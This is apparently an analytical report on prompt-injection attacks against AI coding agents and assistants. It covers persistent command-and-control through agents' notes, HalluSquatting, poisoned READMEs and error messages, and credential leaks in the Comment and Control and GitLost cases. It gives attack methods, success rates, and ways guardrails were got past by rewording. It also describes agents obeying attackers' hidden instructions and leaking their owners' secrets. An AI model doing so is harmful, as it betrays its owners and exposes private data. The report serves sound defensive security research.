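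| Model | Link to a web page | Marketplace add-on | Chat message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60% | 86% | 62% |
| GLM-5 | 38% | 88% | 16% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 84% | 26% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 16% |
| All five | 50% | 78% | 44% |

The C2 version succeeded in 94 per cent of trials on Minimax-M2.5 and 26 per cent on Kimi-K2.5, averaged over the three routes. Kimi often saved the worm's instructions but refused to carry them out after the restart. The marketplace was the most effective route overall, probably because agents treat setup instructions as a normal part of an add-on.

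The table gives a lower bound on success for an attacker who only wants to control one agent. Some agents followed the fetched instructions but didn't pass the worm on, and the researchers counted those trials as failures.

In ninety more trials covering every version of the worm, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times. The instructions were still in the file at the end of every trial. On average, agents carried them out after 78 to 90 per cent of restarts, depending on the route.

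These trials tested whether an agent would fetch and follow an order, not whether it would obey a series of different orders over several weeks, as an attacker with a standing channel would want. The worm also had up to three attempts at each target, with no people in the chat to object. None of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A smaller test ran an adapted C2 version on Hermes, an independently developed agent, using only Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models. The attack succeeded less often there, in ten of twenty trials.

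OpenClaw already had a setting that stopped the worm completely. It runs the agent's tools in a sandbox and discards changes to the procedures file when the session ends, so the worm can't persist into the next session. Zhang and colleagues checked 82 OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub and found that none of them turned the setting on.

### Which of these used GitHub

Of the attacks that reached C2 through prompts, only the one on ChatGPT received its instructions from GitHub. The table also includes Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot and the other C2 case in Brodt and colleagues' collection.

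| Attack | Where the instructions persisted | What started a check-in | Where the orders were |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | Long-term memory | A new conversation or a greeting | GitHub issues |
| Reprompt, January 2026 | The current session only | A chain of repeated requests | The attacker's server |
| Agent Commander on OpenClaw | The heartbeat file | The clock, every thirty minutes | Rehberger's server |
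| Agent Commander on NanoClaw | A scheduled task | The clock | Rehberger's server |
| AgentWorm, C2 version | The file of operating procedures | The start of each session | The attacker's web address |

Reprompt only loosely fits Brodt and colleagues' definition of persistence as survival across sessions, because its instructions lasted for only one session. Brodt and colleagues seem to have counted it because Copilot kept fetching new instructions from the attacker's server while the session was open.

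Rehberger hosted his instructions for ChatGPT on GitHub because url_safe would have blocked his own server. The newer agents seem to have had no filter blocking the researchers' servers, so the researchers didn't need GitHub. The claim that GitHub could serve as a standing source of instructions for today's agents is therefore an inference from two separate findings. These agents will repeatedly fetch and follow instructions from a web address, and the default filters on several coding agents allow GitHub addresses. The inference is a small one, but none of the tests on these agents used GitHub this way.

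### Partial obedience

Conventional malware carries out a valid command the same way each time, but an agent may misread the command, carry out only part of it or refuse. This unreliability is a good reason to doubt that anyone would want to run a network of hijacked agents.

Rehberger's experience supports the doubt. Some of his compromised agents followed the heartbeat instructions only in part, and one eventually ignored them entirely. Another detected the addition to its heartbeat file only later, while condensing its daily notes into a memory file. He also found that Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, caught more of his attacks, but after some testing he could reliably get past it. Rehberger doesn't say on Embrace The Red how many agents he tried, so these reports don't show how common each failure is.

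A standing channel partly makes up for this because the attacker can try again. If an agent obeyed four check-ins out of five, each independently of the others, it would ignore three in a row less than one per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when their worm approached a new target. On DeepSeek-V3.2, 54 per cent of first attempts succeeded, and allowing up to three attempts raised the success rate to 78 per cent.

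But check-ins aren't independent. As far as Rehberger reports, the agent that started ignoring its heartbeat never went back to obeying it. Each retry also gives an agent another chance to notice the planted line, and it may then warn its owner. An attacker without a return channel can't tell whether an agent disobeyed or was switched off.

How much an agent's partial obedience matters depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants one screenshot of one inbox can tolerate several failures, as can one who has hijacked a thousand agents and needs any fifty of them to click on an advertisement. Partial obedience is a much bigger problem for an attacker who needs a precise sequence of steps on a particular machine, where carrying out only part of an order might break something and alert the owner. Rehberger expects attackers to lose some control over what their attacks do, and regards that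 as an additional danger.

### Why not install ordinary malware?

An attacker who can make an agent use a shell could have it download a conventional remote-control program, and would then no longer need the agent. The program would execute every command, and attackers have decades of experience running such software.

When they had the choice, researchers have usually used ordinary malware for C2. Brodt and colleagues find that most attacks that managed to run code then did this. Rehberger did the same in 2024 with Claude's computer-use feature, and again with the coding agent Devin.

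He now argues for staying with prompts, because the attacker doesn't have to install anything and needs less technical skill. The agent already has access to its owner's email and accounts, and it can work out how to use them. There is also no unfamiliar program for security software to find, since the check-ins come from the agent, which the owner installed and expects to use the network.

An attacker can't install lasting malware through some agents. In Rehberger's demonstration, ChatGPT didn't give him a shell on the user's computer, so he could only use prompts. Other agents work on a temporary machine that the provider deletes after each task, along with any malware on it, but instructions in the agent's memory can outlast that machine.

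In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the C2 version fetched its web page with a shell command, and OpenClaw's shell restrictions blocked it every time. The tests therefore don't support their further claim that this version gets round such restrictions because the agent can fetch a web page without the shell. However, the restrictions barely affected how often the worm got into the procedures file. Across all versions, it did so in 75 per cent of trials with the restrictions and 79 per cent without them. If an owner later lifted the restrictions, the instructions would still be there for the agent to follow.

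Ordinary malware is probably the better choice for an attacker on a developer's own computer, where the agent has an unrestricted shell and the machine persists between sessions. The attacker can also use both, keeping the line in the agent's notes in case someone deletes the malware.

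## How coding agents pick up instructions from repositories

An attacker can get a line into an agent's notes only after the agent has read something the attacker wrote. Attackers have many chances to reach coding agents this way, because setting up someone else's project means following a stranger's instructions.

Suppose the baker hears about Doughplan, a popular new program for scheduling ovens, and asks the agent to set it up. The baker knows only the name. The agent has to find the project, read its instructions, follow links to further instructions, run the setup steps and fix whatever goes wrong. Outside text can influence the agent at every step.

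| Step | What the agent does | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the project | Turns "Doughplan" into a GitHub address | Whoever owns the address the model guesses, or the pages a search returns |
| Read the instructions | Opens the README and configuration files | The project's maintainers, and outsiders whose changes they accepted |
| Follow links | Opens pages the README points to | Whoever controls each page at that moment |
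| Run the setup | Installs packages and runs scripts | The authors of the packages and scripts |
| Repair errors | Reads the error message and chooses another command | Whoever wrote the program that failed |

### Finding the repository

A repository's address on GitHub includes its owner's name. People tend to remember the project but not the owner, so they leave the agent to supply the name. If the agent doesn't look it up, the model generates a plausible one. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call the resulting attack HalluSquatting. The attacker finds a wrong address that models tend to invent for a popular project, registers it, and puts instructions there for agents to pick up.

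The researchers first tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without any tools. They asked each model 100 times for the command to download each of fifteen projects. For five famous projects created between 2013 and 2018, the models gave the wrong owner 0.9 per cent of the time. The rate was 92.4 per cent for ten projects created in 2025 and popular at the time of the study. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never gave the right owner.

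Spira and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which included the old projects but few of the new ones. A newer model's training data may include these ten projects, but it won't include a project that became popular last week.

An attacker could exploit only some of the 92.4 per cent, because many of the invented addresses belonged to existing GitHub users and others contained an obvious placeholder such as "username". In 27 per cent of answers about recent projects, the model named an owner that didn't exist on GitHub, so an attacker could register that name. Models often used the project's name as the owner's name, which makes the mistake easy to predict.

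A coding assistant can correct the model's guess at an address by searching the web. In one set of tests on Cursor CLI, the command-line version of Cursor, 93.4 per cent of addresses were right when the assistant searched first. Without a search, 4 of 442 were right. The assistant skipped the search in about a third of the runs that produced an address.

Whether the agent searched depended on the model and the wording of the request, in ways that are hard to predict. Gemini 3 Flash searched 99 per cent of the time when told to clone a project (download a copy of it), but 2 per cent of the time when asked to print the command for doing so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched less often when told to clone (21 per cent) than when asked for the command (49 per cent).

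The researchers then registered the wrong address that models most often gave for another popular project, and asked six coding assistants to clone that project. According to the paper's ethics section, they published only a harmless copy of the real project and added the malicious instructions on their own machine after the download. The instructions had the assistant either run a script that sent out fake access keys or send out a summary of its conversation with the user. Each result comes from twenty trials. Cursor and Gemini CLI have a range in the last column because the researchers tried both tasks on them.

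| Assistant | Fetched the planted repository | Fetched it and carried out the planted task |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 7 of 20 | 4 to 5 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI | 10 of 20 | 4 to 7 of 20 |
| Windsurf | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Cline | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the README right after the download and acted on it. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat did so only after the user asked a further question, such as how to run the project, which someone who has just downloaded a program is quite likely to ask.

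The trials all used one project, for which the researchers had already found that most models gave the same wrong address. The trials show that the attack can work on each assistant, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would run into it. The paper's abstract gives a rate of up to 85 per cent for cloning requests, which matches Cursor CLI's 17 out of 20 but not Windsurf's 20 out of 20.

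The abstract also reports a rate of up to 100 per cent for installing skills. The researchers tested OpenClaw and two related assistants, NanoClaw and ZeroClaw, on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. In the largest test, OpenClaw running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an unregistered name in 127 of 140 attempts. The mistake differed slightly from the one on GitHub. The assistant dropped words from the skill's name or treated the title on the marketplace page as the skill's registered identifier.

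GitHub told the researchers in February 2026 that their report didn't describe a vulnerability in GitHub, where anyone may create a repository under an available name. Cursor's bug bounty excludes this kind of attack. Google filed a bug for its product team, and Cline said it would consider adding warnings. GitHub's answer is partly fair, since GitHub delivered the repository that the assistant requested.

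### Reading the README

*EnvPilot* (2026) describes an agent for setting up projects whose standing instructions are to look first at the files that configure a project's automated builds, then at its lists of dependencies, and only then at the README. Build files come first because they often contain the steps that work best. This order does not protect against a malicious maintainer, who can write all of these files.

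*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of READMEs. Its dataset, ReadSecBench, contains 500 README files from different GitHub projects, 100 for each of five programming languages. The researchers added an instruction, worded as an ordinary step, to the setup or requirements section of each file. An agent that followed it would send a private file to an outside server.

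The main tests used Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had access to files, a terminal and the network. The results were averaged over three random samples of 200 READMEs each. A run counted as a successful attack only if the private data reached the server, so runs in which the agent ignored the instruction, refused it or uploaded the wrong file counted as failures.

The paper gives a success rate of up to 85 per cent. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports rates of about 84 per cent when the instruction was a direct command and about 91 per cent when it was two links away from the README. The second figure is higher than the paper's maximum, and neither the paper nor the article explains the difference.

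All three figures come from tests in which the README was already poisoned and the user had asked the agent to follow it. They measure how often the agent then leaked the file, so they can't be used to estimate how many READMEs on GitHub are dangerous.

The agent was more likely to skip a step worded as a suggestion, apparently because it took the step to be optional. In a smaller test with seven trials per condition, it uploaded a file in six or seven trials when the instruction was at most two links away, but emailed a file in only one or two. Kao and colleagues think the model has learned to be careful with email but hasn't learned that uploading a file can do the same damage.

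In a simulation, four other models called a function that would have leaked data in between 46 and 79 per cent of runs. The call alone counted as a failure, so these rates aren't comparable with the 85 per cent. Another agent, OpenDevin, found the right file and tried to send it, but its sandbox blocked the connection.

#### The fifteen readers

Kao and colleagues also gave fifteen people three poisoned READMEs each to review. The readers noticed nothing abnormal in 53.3 per cent of the 45 reviews, complained only about grammar or odd phrasing in 40 per cent, and had a vague sense that something was inappropriate in 6.6 per cent. None of them identified the planted instruction as suspicious.

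The researchers had asked for comments on clarity and completeness and deliberately didn't mention security, because they wanted to know what people notice when they aren't looking for an attack. The result therefore doesn't tell us how a security reviewer would do. There were only fifteen readers, aged 23 to 30 and all from one European university. Even with a random sample of developers, no detections out of fifteen would be compatible with a true detection rate as high as 18 per cent.

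I still expect most people to do badly at this, because a README for an unfamiliar program is full of commands they don't recognise, and one more doesn't stand out.

### Following links, and why they change

A README often links to the full installation guide, and agents follow these links. In Kao and colleagues' tests, moving the instruction one or two links away from the README made the attack more successful, but success fell when they placed it deeper. They suggest limiting agents to one level of links, but this would still allow attacks from one link away, which succeeded more often than those in the README itself.

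Links also make planted instructions harder to detect. When Kao and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether READMEs were safe, it flagged 90 per cent of those that contained the planted instruction and 30 per cent of those that only linked to it.

A linked page can also change after somebody has checked it. Git stores a project's history as a series of saved versions, called commits. A branch is a named line of development, and its name refers to its newest commit. GitHub's *Getting permanent links to files* explains that an ordinary link to a file uses the branch name, so people who open it at different times may see different contents.

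Suppose Doughplan's README links to an installation guide in the prankster's repository. On Monday, a colleague of the baker's reads the guide carefully and finds nothing wrong. On Tuesday, the prankster edits it. On Wednesday, the agent opens the same link and reads the new version. Doughplan's history shows no change because nobody has edited its README.

To prevent this, GitHub recommends replacing the branch name in the link with a commit hash, an identifier that Git computes from the repository's content and history. If the prankster edits the guide, the new version gets a new hash, and the old link still leads to Monday's text. A tag, the name attached to a release, doesn't give the same guarantee, because maintainers can move it to a different commit.

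A hash also pins only what is in the repository. If Monday's guide includes a script that downloads a file from elsewhere, the script stays the same but the file may change. Developers who pin their dependencies by hash have the same problem.

### Running the setup steps

During setup, the agent installs the packages the project needs. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested what happens when an attacker changes only the name, version or source of a package in a project's setup files. They tried twelve scenarios on nine combinations of a model and a harness (the program that runs the model and its tools). The agents received an ordinary request to set up the project, with no hint about security.

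Most combinations caught obvious misspellings of well-known packages. They did worse with plausible variants, such as the real name without its hyphen. Almost all missed changes of source, where the setup files point the agent to an untrusted server for packages. Such instructions look normal. By a rough count, more than 5,500 README files on GitHub use the option that adds a second package source, usually for good reasons.

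An untrusted package server has the same weakness as a link to a branch. Its operator can offer a harmless package while people review the project and replace it later.

The harness mattered as much as the model. In one comparison, Bagmar and Saraf ran the same model in two harnesses. The agent caught an untrusted source in all ten runs with the first harness, but in only nine of thirty with the second. When they moved the untrusted source from the local machine to an outside web address, the second harness did better. A company therefore can't assume that an agent is safe because the same model did well in a different product.

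The attacker can also put malicious code in the project itself. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) copied twenty real projects and added code that leaks a secret. They gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, four ordinary tasks to do in these copies and ran each task about 480 times.

| Task | Runs in which the secret leaked |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
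| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

These rates are well below 85 per cent and the model is newer, but the attack was different, so the comparison isn't evidence that agents have improved. Running the tests was also the riskiest task for the other agents and models they tried. The agent ran the test files because the user had asked it to, and it seldom inspected them first.

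Giving the agent security rules led to more warnings but didn't clearly reduce the number of leaks. The agent often noticed the problem only after the code had run. Very short, vague requests led to slightly fewer leaks, though it isn't clear why. The paper's abstract suggests this was because the agent stopped sooner, but its results section suggests the agent explored more and came across the malicious code.

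#### The Copilot experiment

Agents also run setup steps when they work on a project their owner knows well. In August 2025, Trail of Bits demonstrated this on a small web application it had built for the purpose. Its researchers posted an issue asking for Spanish and French translations, with further instructions in hidden text. A maintainer who liked the idea could assign the issue to GitHub's Copilot.

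Copilot wrote the translation feature. It also followed the hidden text and ran a script from another GitHub repository, which its firewall allowed. The script changed the project's lock file, a long machine-written list of the exact packages to install, so that the application would use a doctored copy of a real package. The researchers chose the lock file because programmers rarely read changes to it. Copilot then submitted both changes as a pull request for the maintainer to approve. Once the maintainer approved the changes and put the new version online, an attacker could run commands on the application's server by sending it specially made web requests.

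Trail of Bits published the issue and the pull request, so anyone can check that the attack worked. The researchers give no success rate, and they invented the maintainer, so we don't know whether a real maintainer would have noticed the attack.

The script's address used a branch name, so the researchers could have posted the issue while the script was harmless and changed the script just before a maintainer assigned Copilot. Edits made after Copilot had run the script would not have affected that project.

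### Repairing errors

Setup often fails at first, and agents can respond by reading the error and trying something else. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes an agent that repeats this until the software runs or the model generates no further fixes.

This gives influence to whoever writes the error messages, because a program's author can make them recommend any command. Good programmers include suggested fixes to be helpful, and an agent that has just failed has good reason to try one.

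Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), who work with Mozilla's security research programme 0DIN, built an attack around an error message in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. Their repository held an apparently ordinary program that would not run until the user initialised it. When a developer asked Claude Code to get the project running, it installed the requirements, tried the program and got an error that named the initialisation command. Claude Code ran the command, which started a script that looked up a DNS record and executed the text it found there. That text opened a connection to the researchers' server and gave them control of a shell on the developer's machine.

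Here, GitHub was the lure and stored the setup script. The payload came from DNS, whose records can hold short text as well as addresses. The researchers could replace the payload by editing the DNS record, without leaving any trace in the repository.

Hall and Engelbrecht's conclusion that no scanner would catch the attack is true of the payload, which Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* also describes as invisible to code review. But the script that executes whatever a DNS record contains was in the repository, where Claude Code or a human reviewer could have read it, and a reviewer who understood it would probably object. Hall and Engelbrecht don't report how many times they tried the attack, so we can't tell how often it would work.

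Because agents persist in fixing errors, they can even repair a faulty attack. In one of Spira and colleagues' trials, a malicious script contained a syntax error. The agent corrected the error and ran the script again until it had sent out the data.

Some setup agents undo failed steps. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes one, Repo2Run, that saves a snapshot before any command that might change the system and restores it if the command fails. Restoring the snapshot can't retrieve a file that has already been sent off the machine, and an attacker's command may well finish without an error, so it may not trigger a restore.

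### When a fetch becomes command and control

The experiments with READMEs, invented addresses, Copilot and 0DIN's repository all got an agent to act on outside text, but none set up command and control over the agent. In three of the four, an attacker could have sent further commands, but something other than the agent would have received them.

| Experiment | What GitHub supplied | What could take later orders |
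|---|---|---|
| ReadSecBench | READMEs, which the researchers altered and tested themselves | Nothing, because the agent sends the file once |
| HalluSquatting | The repository that the agent fetches by mistake | A conventional bot, if the attacker has the agent install one |
| Trail of Bits | The issue and the script | The web application, after the maintainer puts it online |
| 0DIN | The repository with the setup script | The shell on the developer's machine |

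The Hacker News' *New HalluSquatting Attack Could Trick AI Coding Assistants Into Installing Botnet Malware* (2026) compares the agent in that attack to a delivery van, since the agent only installs the bot. The attack isn't C2 over promptware, and neither are the attacks in Brodt and colleagues' collection that installed ordinary malware.

An editable page can serve as a C2 channel only if the agent reads it more than once. If the agent reads Doughplan's installation guide just once, the prankster can edit the guide before then but can't use it to give that agent a second order.

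The fetch becomes C2 when something makes the agent return to a page that the attacker can still edit. In the bakery's case, a line in the agent's notes did this, but a repository can do it without changing the agent's memory. Many coding assistants automatically load a rules file from the project's folder. Spira and colleagues used these files to plant a single task. If Doughplan's rules file instead contained an instruction to read the project's latest guidelines online before starting work, the agent would fetch them every time the baker used it on the project.

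Repeated runs can have the same effect, even if the agent remembers nothing between them. Some companies rebuild their software every night on a fresh machine, and GitHub can start an agent whenever someone opens an issue. If the agent follows the same branch link on each run, the attacker gets a new chance to give it orders each time. A link that contains a commit hash always leads to the same text, so the attacker can't use it to send anything new.

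Innocent projects also ask contributors to read the latest guidelines, so a defender can't identify this kind of C2 from the request alone. This kind of C2 depends on who can edit the page and whether the agent will act on what it finds there. These experiments didn't test a rules file or a nightly build as a standing channel, so we don't know how long a coding agent would keep following instructions from a page as they became less related to the project.

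## When GitHub carries both the orders and the stolen data

The prankster can give the bakery's agent new orders by editing a page, and can check the result by opening the bakery's website. A thief who wanted the password the bakery uses to order flour would need the agent to send it back. The agent could print the password on the home page, where the thief could read it, but the baker and the customers would see it too.

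Delivering orders and returning data require different permissions. An attacker can deliver orders through any page the agent can read, such as a public GitHub file, but getting data back requires a place where the agent can write and the attacker can read. In his ChatGPT demonstration, Rehberger delivered orders through GitHub but had to use a separate leak to get data out.

Writing to GitHub requires an account or a token, and a coding assistant that only downloads other people's projects may not have one. But an agent that a maintainer sets up to review pull requests or answer issues has to post its output on GitHub, so it can post a stolen password the same way it posts a code review.

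*GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in automated build systems, applies Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" to these agents because they have access to private data, read untrusted content, and can communicate with outsiders. An agent can send data to outsiders just by posting a public comment, even though the data never leaves GitHub.

Researchers had already found this combination in GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent read issues and submit pull requests for its user. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes how Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner placed a malicious issue in a public repository and got an agent to reveal private information about its user.

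Data can also leak through an agent that has no write permission. In October 2025 the researcher Omer Mayraz disclosed CamoLeak, a flaw in Copilot Chat, which answers developers' questions about code. According to Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (2025), hidden text in a pull request could make Copilot Chat search every private repository the developer could open. The stolen data then left through Camo, a GitHub service that fetches outside images for the reader.

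VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* reports that the flaw scored 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale, and that GitHub fixed it by turning off images in Copilot Chat. That closes the return channel but doesn't by itself stop Copilot Chat from reading hidden instructions.

### Comments, commits and logs

The simplest way for an agent to send stolen data back is to post it in a comment. Anyone can read the comments in a public repository, and GitHub normally emails new ones to the person who opened the issue. If the attacker opened the issue, they receive the password by email and still have it even if a maintainer deletes the comment a minute later.

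An agent that can change code can send stolen data to an attacker in a commit. The agent saves the data in a file and submits it in a pull request, and the attacker downloads the file. A file can hold much more data than a comment, and a busy reviewer may mistake it for a by-product of testing.

GitHub Actions also logs each job, and the log can include the output of the agent's commands. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control*, considers this a stealthier route because most users rarely look at the logs, but an attacker can check them for stolen credentials. The credentials then don't need to appear in the discussion that the maintainer reads.

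An agent running in GitHub Actions already has to contact GitHub to read the issue and publish its answer. Putting a stolen password in that answer adds no new destination to its traffic. The attacker later opens the GitHub page on another computer to collect the password, so the two machines never contact each other. A domain filter has no attacker-run server to block, and an investigator won't find one in the connection records.

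An attacker can use GitHub to collect stolen data only if they can read the place where the agent writes. In a private repository, outsiders can't see the comments, commits or logs. An attacker who wants private data therefore looks for an agent that can read it and write somewhere public.

### Comment and Control

Aonan Guan, a security researcher, published his findings on 15 April 2026 and named them Comment and Control, a pun on command and control. He first found the problem in an Anthropic product, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test the same kind of attack on agents from Google and GitHub.

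Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review runs in GitHub Actions and checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied each pull request's title into the model's prompt. Guan opened a pull request with instructions in the title, and Claude ran commands that revealed the job's credentials. Claude included the credentials in its answer, which the tool posted on the pull request as a security finding.

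The program published whatever Claude produced, so Claude didn't have to post the comment itself. Removing an agent's commenting tool therefore doesn't close the return channel if another program publishes the agent's answers.

Google's Gemini CLI Action runs Gemini on GitHub issues and includes each issue's title, text and comments in the prompt. The researchers opened an issue with an injection in the title, then added comments with progressively stronger injections. Gemini posted its own API key, which the project uses to pay for Gemini, in a public comment.

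In the Copilot attack, the researchers wrote an issue with an innocent visible request and further instructions in hidden text. Copilot acted only after a maintainer, unaware of the hidden text, assigned it the issue. It then submitted a pull request containing a file of credentials. GitHub's runtime protections, including a network firewall, did not prevent the leak.

| Agent | What started it | Credentials exposed | Where they appeared | Bounty |
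|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | The attacker opened a pull request | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | The attacker opened an issue and commented on it | A Gemini API key | A comment on the issue | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot | A maintainer assigned the issue to it | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens and a token for Copilot's API | A file in a pull request | $500 |

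The list of credentials could be longer in a real project. Guan warns that this kind of attack can expose any secret available to the job, including ones unrelated to AI, such as the password for publishing a new version of the software.

The credentials also differ in how long they work. GitHub normally cancels a job's own token when the job ends, so an attacker who finds one in a comment may be too late to use it. An API key generally works until its owner cancels it, so the attacker can keep using the model at the owner's expense.

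Guan published screenshots and a test repository showing that the attacks worked, but he doesn't give success rates. The pull request in his Claude example is number 37 in its repository, so he may have needed several attempts.

#### Which projects were exposed

Outsiders usually propose changes from a fork, which is their own copy of a repository. By default, GitHub doesn't give a project's secrets to jobs started by a pull request from a fork. This default would protect many projects from the attack on Claude Code Security Review, because the job would have no project secrets to leak.

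However, an agent can't work without its API key. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* says that most AI integrations therefore use a different trigger, which does supply secrets when a stranger opens a pull request. Guan says only that repositories configured this way exist, and neither source gives a count. If OODA Loop is right, GitHub's default of withholding secrets does little to protect projects that use these agents on outside contributions, because they had to give it up to make the agents work.

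The default also covers only pull requests. Gemini's instructions came from an issue and its comments, which don't involve a fork, so the protection doesn't apply.

#### How the vendors responded

Anthropic rated the flaw in its reviewer as critical and raised its CVSS score from 9.3 to 9.4. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic then blocked one of the commands he had used and added security advice to the documentation. Guan objects that other commands reveal the same information. He would rather list the few tools each agent may use than keep adding to a list of forbidden ones.

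Anthropic is honest about the tool's limits, but its statement leaves the maintainer in an awkward position. People install a security reviewer to check code they don't trust, and pull requests from strangers need checking most.

Google accepted the report on Gemini CLI Action and paid the largest bounty. GitHub initially closed the Copilot report, saying the issue was already known and that it couldn't reproduce the result. Guan sent more evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report, called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation", and said it was looking for ways to restrict access further.

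*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the three companies issued a public advisory or assigned a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known software flaws. This matters particularly to careful projects that pin GitHub Actions to a commit hash, because pinning keeps out security fixes as well as malicious changes, and without an advisory the maintainer may not know there is anything to fix.

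### GitLost

In the Comment and Control attacks, the agents leaked credentials from their own jobs. In July 2026, Sasi Levi of the security company Noma showed that an agent could also copy documents from a private repository to a public one, a flaw he called GitLost.

The target was GitHub Agentic Workflows, which SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* dates to February 2026. A team writes an agent's instructions in plain language, and the agent runs inside GitHub Actions. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that ran whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It also had permission to read the organisation's other repositories, including the private ones.

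Levi wrote an issue that looked like a request from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. An automatic rule assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent read the README files of one public and one private repository, then posted the contents of both as a public comment. Levi says other triggers also worked.

GitHub had guardrails meant to prevent this, but Levi got past them by trying different wordings. An attacker can do the same, because each reply shows whether the last attempt worked. But repeated attempts would leave strange issues on the project's page, and a maintainer might notice them before one succeeded.

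Noma describes the attacker as unauthenticated. This is true in the sense that the attacker needs no password or membership in the victim's organisation, but opening an issue still requires a GitHub account. Noma published the issue and the record of the agent's run in a repository belonging to a Noma account. They are good evidence that the attack works, but they don't show how many organisations have given an agent the same combination of permissions.

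Reports disagree about who was at fault. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's settings. The Next Web's *GitLost* treats the problem as a flaw in GitHub's agent, and says there was no code fix and GitHub had not yet documented the flaw.

The settings were part of the problem. An agent that answers strangers in public rarely needs to read private repositories, and without that permission this one would have had nothing private to post. But someone could easily choose these settings for a good reason, such as letting the agent consult internal code to answer a customer's question. GitHub evidently foresaw the danger, since it built guardrails against it, and that makes the lack of documentation harder to excuse. A warning beside the setting would have helped, even if GitHub could not make the model refuse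 reliably.

### Meged's attacks on the vendors' own repositories

Guan and Levi published evidence from test repositories. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee, targeted agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the repositories where those companies develop their own coding tools. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged demonstrated the attacks live at the Black Hat USA conference in August 2026. The agents were running in their default configurations, so customer misconfiguration could not explain the results. According to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026), one untrusted GitHub issue could be enough to compromise an automated development workflow.

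Meged places most of the blame on the harness. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he describes a chain in which the harness approves a command because it looks safe, then publishes the output by default. Neither decision is wrong by itself, but the command check doesn't cover who will read the output, and the harness publishes it without checking where it came from.

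The Claude Code Security Review and GitLost cases also fit this pattern. Reviewers and helpdesks ordinarily post answers in public, and an answer becomes a leak only when it contains something the agent read earlier. A defender who looks only for suspicious instructions would miss the link between what the agent read and what it posted.

#### Anthropic and the moving boundary

Meged reported several flaws in Claude Code Action, another Anthropic product for GitHub Actions, as configured in the Claude Code repository. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes one that could let an attacker run code on the machine running the job by hiding instructions in an issue, exposing tokens and allowing changes to the repository.

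Anthropic fixed each flaw and paid a bounty, but each fix showed Meged what Anthropic now considered safe, and so where to look next. He objects that paying for one bypass at a time lets a vendor treat each report as closed while the underlying design stays the same. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of careless work, since it runs dozens of checks and each fix stopped the bypass he had reported.

Help Net Security reports that by the final round, Meged could recover secrets without writing anything, without using the logs and without connecting to his own server. SC Media describes a later flaw in which the data left in requests to an attacker-controlled repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This may be the channel Meged meant. If so, Hugging Face played much the same role as GitHub, as a trusted site the agent had ordinary reasons to contact.

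Blocking comments, commits and logs would therefore not have been enough. An agent can leak data through any request it makes if the attacker can see what was requested. GitHub doesn't share its server logs with users, but other platforms may show customers more about who requests their files.

#### Google and OpenAI

Google's flaw was in Gemini CLI, whose repository has more than 100,000 stars. Meged used the security configuration that Google's documentation recommended for jobs that handle untrusted text. It restricted what the agent could do, but Gemini CLI didn't enforce the restriction when the agent ran a command, so a maintainer who followed the documentation exactly could still have been exposed.

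Google published an advisory with the maximum severity of 10.0 and called it an "Update to the Trust Model". Meged prefers this to Anthropic's approach because it presents the flaw as a design problem. The advisory also gave users a public warning, which they had not received after Guan's report on Gemini CLI Action.

The flaw in OpenAI's Codex involved a workflow for finding duplicate issues, which ran more than one agent in the same workspace. An attacker who controlled an earlier agent through an issue could have it leave instructions in a file that the next agent would trust. The sandbox protected the files on a list, but Help Net Security explains that such a list depends on assumptions about which files need protection.

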